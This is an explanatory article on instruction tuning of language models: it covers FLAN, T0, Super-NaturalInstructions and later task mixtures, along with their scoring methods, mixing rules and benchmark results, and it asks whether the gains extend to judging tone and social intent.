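# Instruction tuning and zero-shot performance in language models, and its limits on social judgement

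## Language models and zero-shot tasks

Instruction tuning is further training for a language model that has learned only to continue text. The model is trained on a large collection of tasks, each worded as an instruction and paired with a target answer. The aim is a model that can do a new task from a description alone. Google's FLAN, from 2021, is an early example. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, calls instruction tuning the foundation of the work developers do on a model after its initial training.

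Much of the early evidence for instruction tuning comes from tasks such as answering factual questions, translating, or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Gains on these tasks may or may not carry over to judging tone, intention and manners, which people also ask language models to do. To weigh this evidence, readers need some background on how a language model works before instruction tuning, and on how researchers get and score its answers.

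### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. After "The cat sat on the", a good model gives a high probability to "mat" or "floor" and almost none to "although". During training, a program runs the model over real text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of each token that came next in the text. To produce text, the program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again.

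A model with only this training is a base model. The best-known early example is OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe a model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens of text, mostly web pages, plus books and English Wikipedia. Nothing in that training marks one passage as a question and another as its answer. The model is trained to predict what comes next, whether the text is a recipe, an exam paper or a quarrel on a forum.

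### Fine-tuning and prompting

Fine-tuning is one way to adapt a base model to a particular task. It continues the model's training on labelled examples of that task, which changes its parameters. According to Brown and colleagues, this usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. The results are often strong, but every new task needs a new dataset, and the model may learn accidental patterns in the examples that have little to do with the task.

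A model that has had this training on the task being tested serves as a supervised baseline, against which models without it are compared. The baseline can be quite small. BERT-Large, with about 340 million parameters, averaged 69.0 on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks, after fine-tuning on the suite's training data. GPT-3, which is roughly 500 times larger, averaged 71.8 when given 32 worked examples per task. The best fine-tuned system at the time scored 89.0.

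The other method is prompting, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The user writes a prompt, the text the model receives as input, and treats the model's continuation as the answer. A few-shot prompt gives worked examples before the case to be solved. For GPT-3 there were typically 10 to 100 of these, as many as fitted into its window of 2,048 tokens. A one-shot prompt gives a single example, and a zero-shot prompt describes the task without giving any examples.

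"Zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no worked examples. The training text may well have included thousands of film reviews with star ratings. Researchers also use the term differently. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), who presented FLAN in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, learned by email that GPT-3's "zero-shot" prompts for two reading-comprehension datasets included worked examples from the same passage as the test question.

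Zero-shot use is the most convenient for the user but the hardest for the model, and it can be hard for a person too. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a person told only to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" would not know which columns to include.

### Why a base model may not answer

Suppose the prompt is "The acting was wooden and the plot made no sense. Is this review positive or negative?" A person would answer the question, but a base model predicts how a document that starts with these words is likely to continue. It could reasonably predict "Negative", a second question, as on a school worksheet, or another complaint about the film. The model may therefore not produce the word "negative", even though its parameters may contain everything needed to tell praise from complaint.

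Wei and colleagues found that the 137-billion-parameter base model behind FLAN could continue the text of a prompt instead of following its instruction. When asked to translate the sentence "The dog runs." into French, the model continued with "The dog runs after the cat". With prompts of this kind, it scored close to zero on most tasks that call for a written-out answer.

Prompts for base models imitate documents in which the answer would naturally come next. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) puts "Input:" before a film review and "Sentiment:" after it. Few continuations are then plausible besides a word like "Positive" or "Negative", and a couple of completed examples above the review leave even fewer.

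LAMBADA, a test in which the model must predict the last word of a passage, shows how much examples can help a model answer in the right form. The passage alone doesn't indicate that exactly one word should follow, so a base model also puts probability on longer continuations. When Brown and colleagues recast the test as filling in a blank and gave GPT-3 several solved examples, its accuracy was 86.4%, compared with 76.2% zero-shot. With only one solved example, accuracy was 72.5%, lower than with none.

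### Reading an answer off the probabilities

When the possible answers are known in advance, researchers can use likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to those answers instead of having it generate one. For example, the prompt can end with "Is this review positive? Answer:", and the researcher checks the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. The more probable one counts as the model's answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "no" has 0.05, the method ignores the remaining 0.93, which belongs to other tokens. "No" has 0.05 / 0.07, or about 71%, of the two options' combined probability, so the review counts as negative, even though the model would probably have produced something else if it had generated an answer freely.

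Longer answers need a correction. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long option tends to lose to a short one whatever the question. For most multiple-choice tasks Brown and colleagues compared likelihood per token instead. On three datasets they used a ratio:

score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:")

The denominator is the probability of the same words after "Answer:" with no question, which removes the advantage of phrases that are common everywhere.

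Synonyms cause a different problem, which Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named and analysed in *Surface Form Competition*. Suppose the listed options are "yes" and "no", and the model gives "no" a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.30, and "yeah" and "definitely" another 0.20 between them. Affirmative answers total 0.50, yet likelihood scoring returns "no". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that synonyms cannot change the outcome if the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. In this example the outside total is 0.30 and the gap is 0.10, so synonyms can change the outcome.

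A model may also favour one answer before it has any evidence. Zhao and colleagues replaced the film review in a two-example prompt with the string "N/A". An unbiased model would give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They correct for this bias by dividing each option's probability by its probability for "N/A". A review that scores 58% positive is then classified as negative, because its corrected scores are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for negative. Across their tasks, this correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

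The wording and layout of the prompt matter just as much. Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the four examples in a prompt could move the accuracy of a smaller, 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on film reviews from 54.3%, barely above chance, to 93.4%. A low score from one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot do the task.

### The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores

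GPT-3's results made the difference between the two kinds of prompt hard to overlook. On SuperGLUE's development questions its average was 58.2 zero-shot and 73.2 few-shot. Individual datasets varied a great deal, as these percentages from Brown and colleagues show:

| Task | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 41.5 | 44.7 |
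| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 29.9 | 36.6 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3 | 71.2 | 60.5 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 88.3 | 88.6 | 90.1 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 51.4 | 51.5 | 78.5 |

On WebQuestions the score nearly tripled with no change to the parameters, so the model must already have contained the facts, and the zero-shot prompt did not elicit them. The effect is starker on a standard set of positive and negative film reviews, where guessing gives 50%. The base model that Wei and colleagues used scored 51.0% without examples and 92.3% with five in the prompt. A supervised baseline reached 97.5%. Five reviews are hardly enough to teach a model to recognize praise, but they can show it that the answer should be one word and which words it can choose from.

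Wei and colleagues started from this gap. They suggest that one potential reason for it is that a prompt without examples looks too little like the text the model was first trained on. If so, further training on tasks phrased as instructions might make a request without examples work about as well as one with them. This would be useful because most people who want a review classified will type the question without first collecting and labelling a dozen reviews. Brown and colleagues add that one-shot, or sometimes even zero-shot, use seems the fairest comparison with people, who often need only a brief instruction.

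The explanation does not fit every row of the table. On ARC Challenge, examples demonstrating the format raised GPT-3's score by only a tenth of a point and left it 27 points behind the fine-tuned system.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and kappa

Most of the scores so far are accuracies. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the correct label, and it is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. For example, if 90 of 100 replies in an online discussion are polite and 10 are rude, a program that always answers "polite" is 90% accurate but identifies none of the rude replies.

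The F1 score looks at one class at a time. It combines precision (of the replies that the program marked rude, how many were rude?) with recall (of the rude replies, how many did it find?) as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program that always answers "polite" has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1 for that class, which gives an F1 of 0.95. Its F1 for "rude" is 0 because it finds none of the rude replies. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, here 0.47, so the ten rude replies count as much as the ninety polite ones. Some papers instead report a weighted F1, which weights each class by its size, as *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) does for three sentiment datasets with unbalanced test sets. The same program would have a weighted F1 of 0.85 on the 100 replies, so macro and weighted scores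 are not interchangeable.

Cohen's kappa asks how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each side uses each label. The do-nothing program labels every item "polite", and 90% of the correct labels are "polite", so chance agreement is 0.90. The observed agreement is also 0.90, so kappa is 0. A perfect match gives a kappa of 1. Researchers use kappa to compare a model's labels with human labels, and to compare two human annotators.

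A second program might find 6 of the 10 rude replies and wrongly flag 6 polite ones. It would make 10 mistakes, the same number as the first.

| Program | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "polite" | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Finds 6 of 10 rude replies, with 6 false alarms | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

Published results show the same effect. Few-shot GPT-3 had an accuracy of 75.6% but an F1 of only 52.0 on CommitmentBank, one of the SuperGLUE tasks. Accuracy alone is close to useless for measuring how well a model detects rudeness, sarcasm or harassment, because the class of interest is usually rare.

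### Two tasks

CommitmentBank is a test of entailment, also known as natural language inference. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The committee postponed the vote until Friday" implies that the committee did not vote on Thursday. Anyone who knows the language can work this out from the two sentences, whoever wrote them. GPT-3 did poorly at entailment. It scored 34.5% zero-shot and 40.2% few-shot on the hardest round of ANLI, an entailment dataset whose makers chose questions to make existing models fail. Guessing would score about 33%.

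In the other task, the model decides whether the email reply "Thanks for finally getting back to me" is rude. Between old friends, it may be a joke. From a manager to a new employee, it is probably a reprimand, and a sender writing in a second language may have meant nothing by "finally." The words are as plain as those about the committee, but the answer depends on a relationship and an intention that the text does not state.

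Each of the two tasks has a short text, a question and a fixed list of answers, and can be given in a prompt as a one-line instruction. Does a method that helps with the first task help as much with the second?

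## How instruction tuning on a task mixture works

Instruction tuning trains a model on a task mixture, a collection of datasets that developers have rewritten as instructions with target answers and that are sampled in set proportions. Whether the method carries over from entailment to tasks involving rude emails depends partly on what the mixture contains. The early public mixtures drew mostly on datasets that researchers had already built for other purposes, so they have the same gaps in coverage.

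### What counts as instruction tuning

A method counts as instruction tuning only if it updates the model's own parameters, trains on many tasks at once, and begins every example with a description of its task in ordinary language.

Single-task fine-tuning lacks the variety of a task mixture. A classifier trained only to judge the sentiment of film reviews needs no instruction, because it has only one task.

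Multi-task training without instructions gives a model varied tasks but no descriptions of them. T5, a Google model that came before FLAN, was trained on many tasks together, with a short tag marking each one. For an entailment question from CommitmentBank, the input began with "cb". Such a tag works if it appeared in training, but the tag of a new dataset would give the model no useful information about the task. Other projects put all their datasets into one fixed question format. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, note that models trained this way typically fail on new prompts and on tasks that the format cannot express. To test whether the descriptions matter, Wei and colleagues trained versions of their model on bare inputs ("The dog runs.") and on inputs with only a dataset name in front. Both did substantially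 worse on new tasks than the version trained on full instructions.

Prompt tuning does not change the model's parameters. It learns a short series of vectors, ten in the experiments of Wei and colleagues, and places them before the input, where the tokens of a written prompt would go. The vectors do not correspond to actual words, and each task has its own set.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, also keeps the original parameters frozen, but it is a way to do instruction tuning rather than an alternative to it. The data and training objective can stay the same, while training adjusts far fewer parameters. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, write the update as W′ = W + BA, where W is a frozen matrix of parameters and B and A are two much thinner matrices that training adjusts. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have width 8, training adjusts about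 65,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W.

Preference tuning usually comes after instruction tuning and needs a different kind of data: two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. In the version that Han and colleagues give, known as direct preference optimisation, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(chosen) / P₀(chosen)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)) ] )

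P is the probability the model now gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before preference tuning began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. At the start P equals P₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Instruction tuning uses a single target answer, with no rejected one, and counts every other answer as equally wrong. This hardly matters for a question about a capital city, but a delicate email might have several acceptable replies and a few that would give offence.

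Researchers sometimes call a model instruction-tuned even if it was also trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), for example, lists OpenAI's InstructGPT among instruction-tuned models. A gain measured on such a model may come from either the instruction tuning or the reinforcement learning.

### The training loss

Instruction tuning uses the same arithmetic as next-token training, restricted to the answer. If x is the instruction together with the input, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the target answer, the loss for one example is

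loss = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer. At each position, the model receives the instruction, the input and the preceding tokens of the correct answer, and the loss is high when it gives the next correct token a low probability.

In the earlier film-review example, the model gave "no" a probability of 0.05, "yes" 0.02, and all other tokens together 0.93. Suppose "no" is correct. Likelihood scoring already picks the right answer, since it compares only the two options. The loss is still −log 0.05, about 3.0, because it uses the probability of "no" among all tokens in the vocabulary. Training that raises this probability to 0.90 lowers the loss to 0.1, and most of the added probability comes from continuations that don't answer the question. A large fall in the loss can therefore mean that the model has learned to answer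 in the expected form, without any change in how it classifies the review.

Han and colleagues divide the summed loss by the total number of answer tokens in the data, so every token counts equally and long answers carry more weight than short ones. A sixty-token summary contributes sixty terms to the loss, while the one-word label "rude" contributes one. A classification dataset can therefore supply a tenth of the examples but have far less than a tenth of the influence on the parameters.

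The instruction tokens usually don't count toward the loss. In T0, which Webson and colleagues trained, this follows from the architecture. One half of the network processes the input and the other half generates the answer, so the model never learns to produce the input.

Shi tried the alternative of counting the instruction tokens in the training loss too, on seven instruction-tuning datasets. It helped most where long instructions came with short answers, and where there were few training examples. Models trained this way fitted their training answers less closely but predicted answers in a separate dataset better, which Shi takes as a sign of less overfitting. Most social classification tasks also pair a long text with a one-word answer. However, the datasets where the method did well were general, such as a collection of programming requests, so its value for judging tone is a guess.

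### The FLAN recipe

Wei and colleagues wrote no new datasets for FLAN. They took 62 public ones and sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task:

- entailment
- reading comprehension
- commonsense reasoning
- reading comprehension that needs common sense
- sentiment
- factual questions without a source text
- paraphrase detection
- working out what a pronoun refers to
- turning structured data into sentences
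- translation
- summarisation
- a miscellaneous group, with grammar judgements and mathematics among others

They then wrote ten templates for each dataset. A template is a fixed wording with gaps for the fields of an example. A record in an entailment dataset might hold the sentence "The committee postponed the vote until Friday", a second sentence, "The committee did not vote on Thursday", and the label "entailment". One template could turn this record into:

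> The committee postponed the vote until Friday. Can we conclude that "The committee did not vote on Thursday"?
>
> OPTIONS: Yes / It's impossible to say / No

The target answer is "Yes". Another template might put the question first or call the two sentences "premise" and "hypothesis". For each training example, the program picks one of the dataset's templates at random. Each dataset has its own templates, instead of sharing them with its cluster, because even similar datasets need slightly different questions, such as one about a film and one about a restaurant.

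Up to three of the ten templates reverse the task. With a sentiment dataset, the model normally receives a review and predicts its label. In a reversed template, it receives the label and the target is the whole review, so it practises writing reviews as well as classifying them.

Wei and colleagues added the word OPTIONS and a list of the available answers to classification prompts. Without the list, synonyms such as "yeah" can take probability away from "yes". Tasks that call for free text, such as translation, have no list.

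FLAN's prompts read like requests to a person, but they are short. Wang and colleagues report that the average FLAN instruction is 8.2 words long, which leaves little room to explain, for example, what should count as a negative review.

### The mixing rule

The datasets differ enormously in size. If the program sampled every example with equal probability, a few large datasets would fill most of the training. Wei and colleagues limited this in two ways. They kept at most 30,000 training examples from any dataset, and they set a mixing maximum of 3,000, which means that examples beyond the first 3,000 earn a dataset no extra sampling weight. If nᵢ is the number of examples kept from dataset i, its share of the samples is

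shareᵢ = min(nᵢ, 3,000) / Σⱼ min(nⱼ, 3,000)

For a mixture of three datasets, the rule works out as follows:

| Examples in dataset | Share with no maximum | Weight under the maximum | Share with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 91% | 3,000 | 50% |
| 2,500 | 8% | 2,500 | 42% |
| 500 | 2% | 500 | 8% |

The largest dataset still dominates, but the smallest has five times its former share. The maximum limits only how often the program draws from a dataset, so the program can still draw any of the 30,000 examples.

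The base model was LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter model that Google had trained on web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Instruction tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each and took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores. That comes to about 246 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the 2.49 trillion in the base model's original training text. Nearly all of what FLAN learned about people and their manners must therefore have come from the original training.

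The same figures give a rough estimate of how often each example was used in training. If an example averages 200 tokens, the run covers about 1.2 million examples, with about 20,000 from each large dataset. Training would then skip many of the examples in a dataset of 30,000, but go through a dataset of fewer than 3,000 more than six times. Under this rule, a small, careful dataset about social behaviour would therefore be repeated more often than a large one, but would still carry less weight.

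FLAN is a family of models. Wei and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of task they wanted to test, and left that kind of task out of the model's training mixture.

### T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions

T0 appeared within weeks of FLAN and uses the same idea. BigScience, an open project with hundreds of volunteer researchers, built it with 11 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as FLAN. Like FLAN, T0 draws on a collection of 62 datasets. BigScience trained the main model on 39 of them and kept the rest for testing or for T0+ and T0++, two variants of the same size trained on more datasets.

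T0 differs from FLAN mainly in its templates. Webson and colleagues put out an open call for prompts, and 36 people at 24 institutions answered. The guidelines encouraged variety and required only that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task could understand the prompt. One template for spotting duplicate questions is written as if by a Quora administrator who wants to know whether two posts can be merged. The datasets in T0's mixture have about eight templates each. As in FLAN, some templates reverse the task, for example by having the model write a document that fits a given summary.

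T0's mixing rule does much less to even out the datasets. It samples each dataset in proportion to its size, except that a dataset with more than 500,000 examples counts as having 500,000 divided by its number of templates. Dataset sizes vary by a factor of about a hundred, so one with a few thousand examples can make up almost none of the training mixture.

Super-NaturalInstructions is far larger, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, contributed by 88 people. Its task instructions are also longer. Each includes a definition, averaging 56.6 words, and examples of correct and incorrect answers with explanations. Wang and colleagues encouraged contributors to reuse the instructions given to each dataset's original annotators where possible. This could matter for a label like "toxic", because its meaning depends on the annotators' guidelines, which an eight-word question cannot convey.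 Each task is limited to 6,500 examples, so the collection needs less correction for differences in task size.

Its headline numbers are hard to compare with FLAN's for two reasons. First, each way of turning an input into an output counts as a separate task, so a single dataset can supply several. MultiNLI supplies four of the entailment tasks. Second, Tk-Instruct, the main model that Wang and colleagues trained on the collection, receives the definition plus two worked examples by default. Results in that setting are few-shot in the sense used here, even though the model has never trained on the task.

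### Flan 2022 and OPT-IML

Later in 2022 developers began to merge these collections. Google's Flan 2022 collection combines the FLAN datasets with those of T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions, and adds some problems whose target answers include the reasoning. It mixes prompts with and without worked examples so that one model learns to handle both. Google trained the Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM models on it. For OPT-IML, Meta pooled eight existing collections into about 2,000 tasks and used them to tune its OPT base models.

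| Mixture | Size | Instructions | Models tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN (2021) | 62 datasets | Ten short templates per dataset | LaMDA-PT, 137 billion parameters |
| T0 (2021) | 39 datasets | About eight varied templates per dataset | T5, 11 billion |
| Super-NaturalInstructions (2022) | 1,616 tasks, of which 757 train the English model | One long definition per task, with examples | T5, up to 11 billion |
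| Flan 2022 | 1,836 tasks | Pooled from earlier collections | T5 and PaLM, up to 540 billion |
| OPT-IML (2022) | About 2,000 tasks | Pooled from earlier collections | OPT, 30 and 175 billion |

Merging collections makes a mixture larger but not necessarily much more varied, because the same well-known datasets appear in several of them. For example, IMDB film reviews are in both FLAN and T0.

### Benchmark-level and example-level instructions

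All five mixtures consist mainly of benchmark-level instructions, which someone writes once for a dataset and a program reuses for every example. For instance, "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" fits thousands of reviews because it mentions nothing particular to any of them. In Super-NaturalInstructions, each definition is used for an average of 3,106 examples.

With example-level instructions, each training example has its own uniquely worded request, such as "Write to my landlord, who has ignored two emails about the heating. Be firm, but I have to renew the lease in March." InstructGPT's data are closer to this kind. Wang and colleagues count 14,378 instructions in them, compared with 620 in FLAN.

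Benchmark-level instructions take little effort to produce, and they come with labels that someone has already checked. But everything specific to a case has to come from the fields of the dataset. If a dataset of emails does not record who wrote to whom, no template can supply it, and the model will practise judging rudeness without that information. The request to the landlord includes the relationship, the history and what the writer stands to lose, but it has no single correct answer to score against. That is one reason benchmark-level data are so well suited to measurement.

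### Social tasks in the mixtures

The published dataset lists show that these models had little training in judging people. In FLAN, the only plainly social cluster is sentiment, which has four of the 62 datasets: IMDB and SST-2 (film reviews), Yelp (business reviews) and Sentiment140 (tweets). Each has far more than 3,000 examples, so it gets the maximum weight. Together they supply at least 4/62, or about 6.5%, of the samples in a mixture of all the datasets. Their share of the answer tokens is surely lower, because most of their templates call for answers of a word or two.

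No other task in FLAN requires the model to judge politeness, irony, offence or what a speaker is implying. A few datasets have social material in the input but use it for a different kind of task. SAMSum, for instance, contains chats between friends, which the model has to summarise.

Six of T0's 39 datasets (15%) are social. Five of the six are again sentiment datasets, made up of reviews of products, apps, films or businesses. People write reviews to tell strangers what they think, so a reader has to infer much less from them than from a message to a friend. The sixth, Social IQa, is closer to social judgement. Its multiple-choice questions describe a small everyday event and are about why someone acted as they did, how another person will feel, or what will happen next. Without the sentiment datasets, the social share of T0 is one dataset in 39, or under 3%.

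T0 might have had more practice with hostile or ironic remarks, which are much more common on forums than in app reviews, but Webson and colleagues deliberately left out datasets with potentially harmful content, especially those built from forums and social media. They name Sentiment140 and Hate Speech 18, a set of posts from a white supremacist forum. They wanted to avoid training the model to produce such text. Leaving out these datasets also removed practice in recognising it.

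Super-NaturalInstructions is broader. Besides sentiment, its published task list has categories for toxic language, irony, stereotypes, ethics and negotiation strategy, and it includes tasks made from Social IQa. Together these probably make up about a tenth of the 1,616 tasks, mostly sentiment and toxic language, with only a couple on irony. Flan 2022 and OPT-IML both include Super-NaturalInstructions, so they contain these tasks too. OPT-IML also uses an older collection, CrossFit, which adds datasets on hate speech, emotion and irony in tweets.

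Category names are a poor guide to how much social judgement a task requires. Wang and colleagues list seven tasks under "dialogue act recognition", which normally means identifying what a speaker is doing with an utterance, such as asking, promising or refusing. In one of the seven, the model must assign descriptions of a chatbot and its user to one of 47 domains, such as ordering pizza. Another task in the collection uses anecdotes from Scruples, a dataset in which internet users judge who was in the wrong, but the model only has to supply a title.

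These shares affect how a poor result should be interpreted. If FLAN is bad at detecting sarcasm, instruction tuning may be unable to help with such tasks, or the mixture may have contained nothing like them. Testing FLAN alone cannot show which explanation is right. Super-NaturalInstructions and its successors allow a somewhat fairer test, though they still include far more translation and question answering than irony.

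### Task mixtures in later training pipelines

Since 2022 developers have relied less on old benchmarks for instruction data. Han and colleagues describe three sources: people write the data, a stronger model generates it, or the model improves on its own earlier outputs. When a stronger model supplies the target answers, the model being trained learns the stronger model's judgement of what is rude or kind, rather than human annotators' judgement.

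Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024 with its data and code, shows how the proportions have changed. Its developers apply instruction tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The instruction-tuning stage uses about 939,000 prompts. Roughly 90,000, just under a tenth, come from Flan 2022. Most of the others are real user conversations, safety examples, and synthetic problems in mathematics and programming.

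The institute also uses task mixtures before the instruction-tuning stage. The last part of base training for OLMo 2, its fully open language model, draws on a smaller pool of selected text that includes about 17 billion tokens of Flan data, some seventy times the amount of text used in FLAN's whole tuning run in 2021. Olmo 3, from November 2025, also includes instruction data in the middle stage of its training. During these stages the model still predicts every token, including those in the instructions, much as in the method that Shi tested.

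Such a model still counts as a base model, but it has already been trained on many tasks phrased as instructions. Earlier base models had probably been trained on some too. Webson and colleagues point out that the web is full of trivia pages, which are in effect training data for answering factual questions. Developers now add such material deliberately and in bulk. Comparing LaMDA-PT with FLAN, its instruction-tuned version, measured the effect of instruction tuning fairly cleanly. The same before-and-after comparison for OLMo 2 will tend to understate the effect of training on instructions, because part of that effect is already present in the base model.

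## How unseen tasks are defined and how much performance improves

The argument for instruction tuning is that training a model on some tasks makes it better at others. To test this, researchers compare a tuned model with its base model on tasks left out of the tuning data. The result depends on how different a task must be from the training tasks to count as unseen.

### Unseen examples, datasets and types of task

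Suppose developers tune a model on 20,000 IMDB film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". An IMDB review outside those 20,000 is an unseen example. A set of Yelp restaurant reviews is an unseen dataset, because the texts are new even though the model was tuned on the same question and the same two answers. Sentiment classification is an unseen type of task only if the tuning data included no sentiment data.

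The claim for instruction tuning is that it improves performance on unseen types of task, not just on unseen examples of familiar tasks, which any decent supervised baseline can handle. Wei and colleagues test this strictly, counting a dataset as unseen only if the tuning mixture contains nothing from any task cluster the dataset belongs to. FLAN's published scores therefore come from several models, each tuned without the cluster it was tested on.

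The rule works only as well as the clusters separate tasks that need different skills, and paraphrase detection overlaps with entailment. Two sentences are paraphrases when each entails the other, and "The firm sacked its accountant" and "The company's accountant lost her job" nearly meet that test. A model tuned on paraphrase data has practised most of what entailment requires, even if none of its training datasets is labelled as entailment. Wei and colleagues saw the problem and dropped the paraphrase cluster when testing entailment, and the entailment cluster when testing paraphrase detection.

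Webson and colleagues, who developed T0, held out entailment, pronoun resolution, sentence completion and word-sense tasks but kept paraphrase data in the training mixture. This makes T0's entailment scores a weaker test of generalisation than FLAN's. They held out sentence completion partly because they thought it might be too similar to entailment, and they call the division of language tasks into types "fuzzy".

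Even FLAN's rule allows some overlap between training and test data. QNLI, one of its entailment datasets, is a reworked version of the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, which stays in the training mixture when entailment is held out. The overlap can't have helped much, since FLAN scored 59.6% on QNLI, where guessing gives 50%. In Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang and colleagues avoided such overlap by removing every training task that shares a source dataset with a test task.

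A task can also be unseen in tuning but present in the base model's original training text. Wei and colleagues searched that text for runs of roughly 13 words that also occur in the test questions. They found many, mostly in background passages rather than in questions with their answers. They then compared accuracy on the clean questions, those without matches, with accuracy on all questions. Apart from four datasets with almost no clean questions, accuracy was more than 1% lower on the clean questions in only two datasets, ReCoRD and PIQA.

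Social tasks are also hard to divide into seen and unseen types. Product reviews contain plenty of sarcastic praise, so sarcasm detection is not entirely new to a model tuned on them. A good score looks more impressive if researchers classify sarcasm detection as an unseen task type than if they treat it as closely related to sentiment analysis.

### FLAN before and after tuning

In the best-known result, zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. For both counts, Wei and colleagues used the template that did best on each dataset's development questions, so they needed labelled examples to pick the wording. Webson and colleagues instead report the median over all their prompts, because selecting a prompt this way leaks information from the test task.

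The comparison with GPT-3 also mixes the effect of instruction tuning with the effect of a different base model. FLAN beat GPT-3 by a wide margin on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The whole lead came from FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, which scored 81.0% before any instruction tuning, while FLAN averaged 80.2%.

A comparison of FLAN with LaMDA-PT is more informative. These zero-shot figures average over FLAN's templates:

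| Dataset | Base model | FLAN | Supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 (entailment) | 39.6 | 47.7 | 57.4 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 53.7 | 69.1 | 90.4 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 51.0 | 92.6 | 97.5 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 76.9 | 94.1 | 95.5 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 41.4 | 69.9 | 87.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 18.4 | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| Story Cloze (choosing a story's ending) | 79.5 | 92.2 | 89.2 |
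| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 35.5 | 45.6 |
| WebNLG (data into sentences, ROUGE-1) | 13.9 | 50.6 | 83.5 |

BLEU and ROUGE measure how much the output's wording overlaps with a reference text, and the other rows show accuracy. The supervised baselines vary in strength. The Story Cloze baseline is BERT-Large, a far smaller model than FLAN, while the MRPC baseline is an 11-billion-parameter T5.

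The gains are large but very uneven. Tuning nearly quintupled the translation score but added only eight points on ANLI, where guessing gives 33%. Sentiment analysis is the closest of these tasks to social judgement, and FLAN did well on it without any sentiment data in its tuning mixture. It came within five points of the supervised baselines on film reviews but fell 17 points short on tweets, though the tweet labels in Sentiment140 come from the emoticons people used and are noisy.

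Some of the scores are also less precise than they look. On CommitmentBank, FLAN averaged 64.1%, against 42.9% for its base model, but the standard deviation across templates was 14.7 points. The test has only 56 questions, so each one accounts for almost two percentage points.

### Tasks where instructions are redundant

FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks. Wei and colleagues call this a negative result and point out that these tasks amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph. HellaSwag, for example, gives the start of a description and four possible continuations. A base model already picks the most likely continuation, so an instruction to do so is largely redundant.

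Results from T0 give some support to this reading. With instructions in the prompt, its median score on HellaSwag was 33.65%. When Webson and colleagues removed the instructions, the score rose to 57.93%, level with FLAN. Removing them made no substantial difference on Winogrande, a pronoun task. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found a similar split between base and tuned versions of Qwen-3, a family of open models. The base models did slightly better at choosing "a" or "an" to suit what followed. The tuned models did much better at choosing "is" or "are" when the choice depended on arithmetic, a focus of instruction tuning.

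Redundancy does not fully explain the results. Story Cloze also involves choosing the most likely continuation, yet FLAN gained nearly 13 points on it. FLAN's losses were small, at a point or less each on HellaSwag, Winogrande and a third dataset, WSC273. Across the seven tasks, FLAN made two clear gains and nearly tied on several others, so the negative result is mild.

If redundancy is the right explanation, instructions should help with tasks like judging whether an email is rude, because nothing in the email shows that the reader wants that judgement, so someone has to ask for it. The result therefore shouldn't be read as early evidence that instruction tuning fails on social judgement.

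### What FLAN's gain depends on

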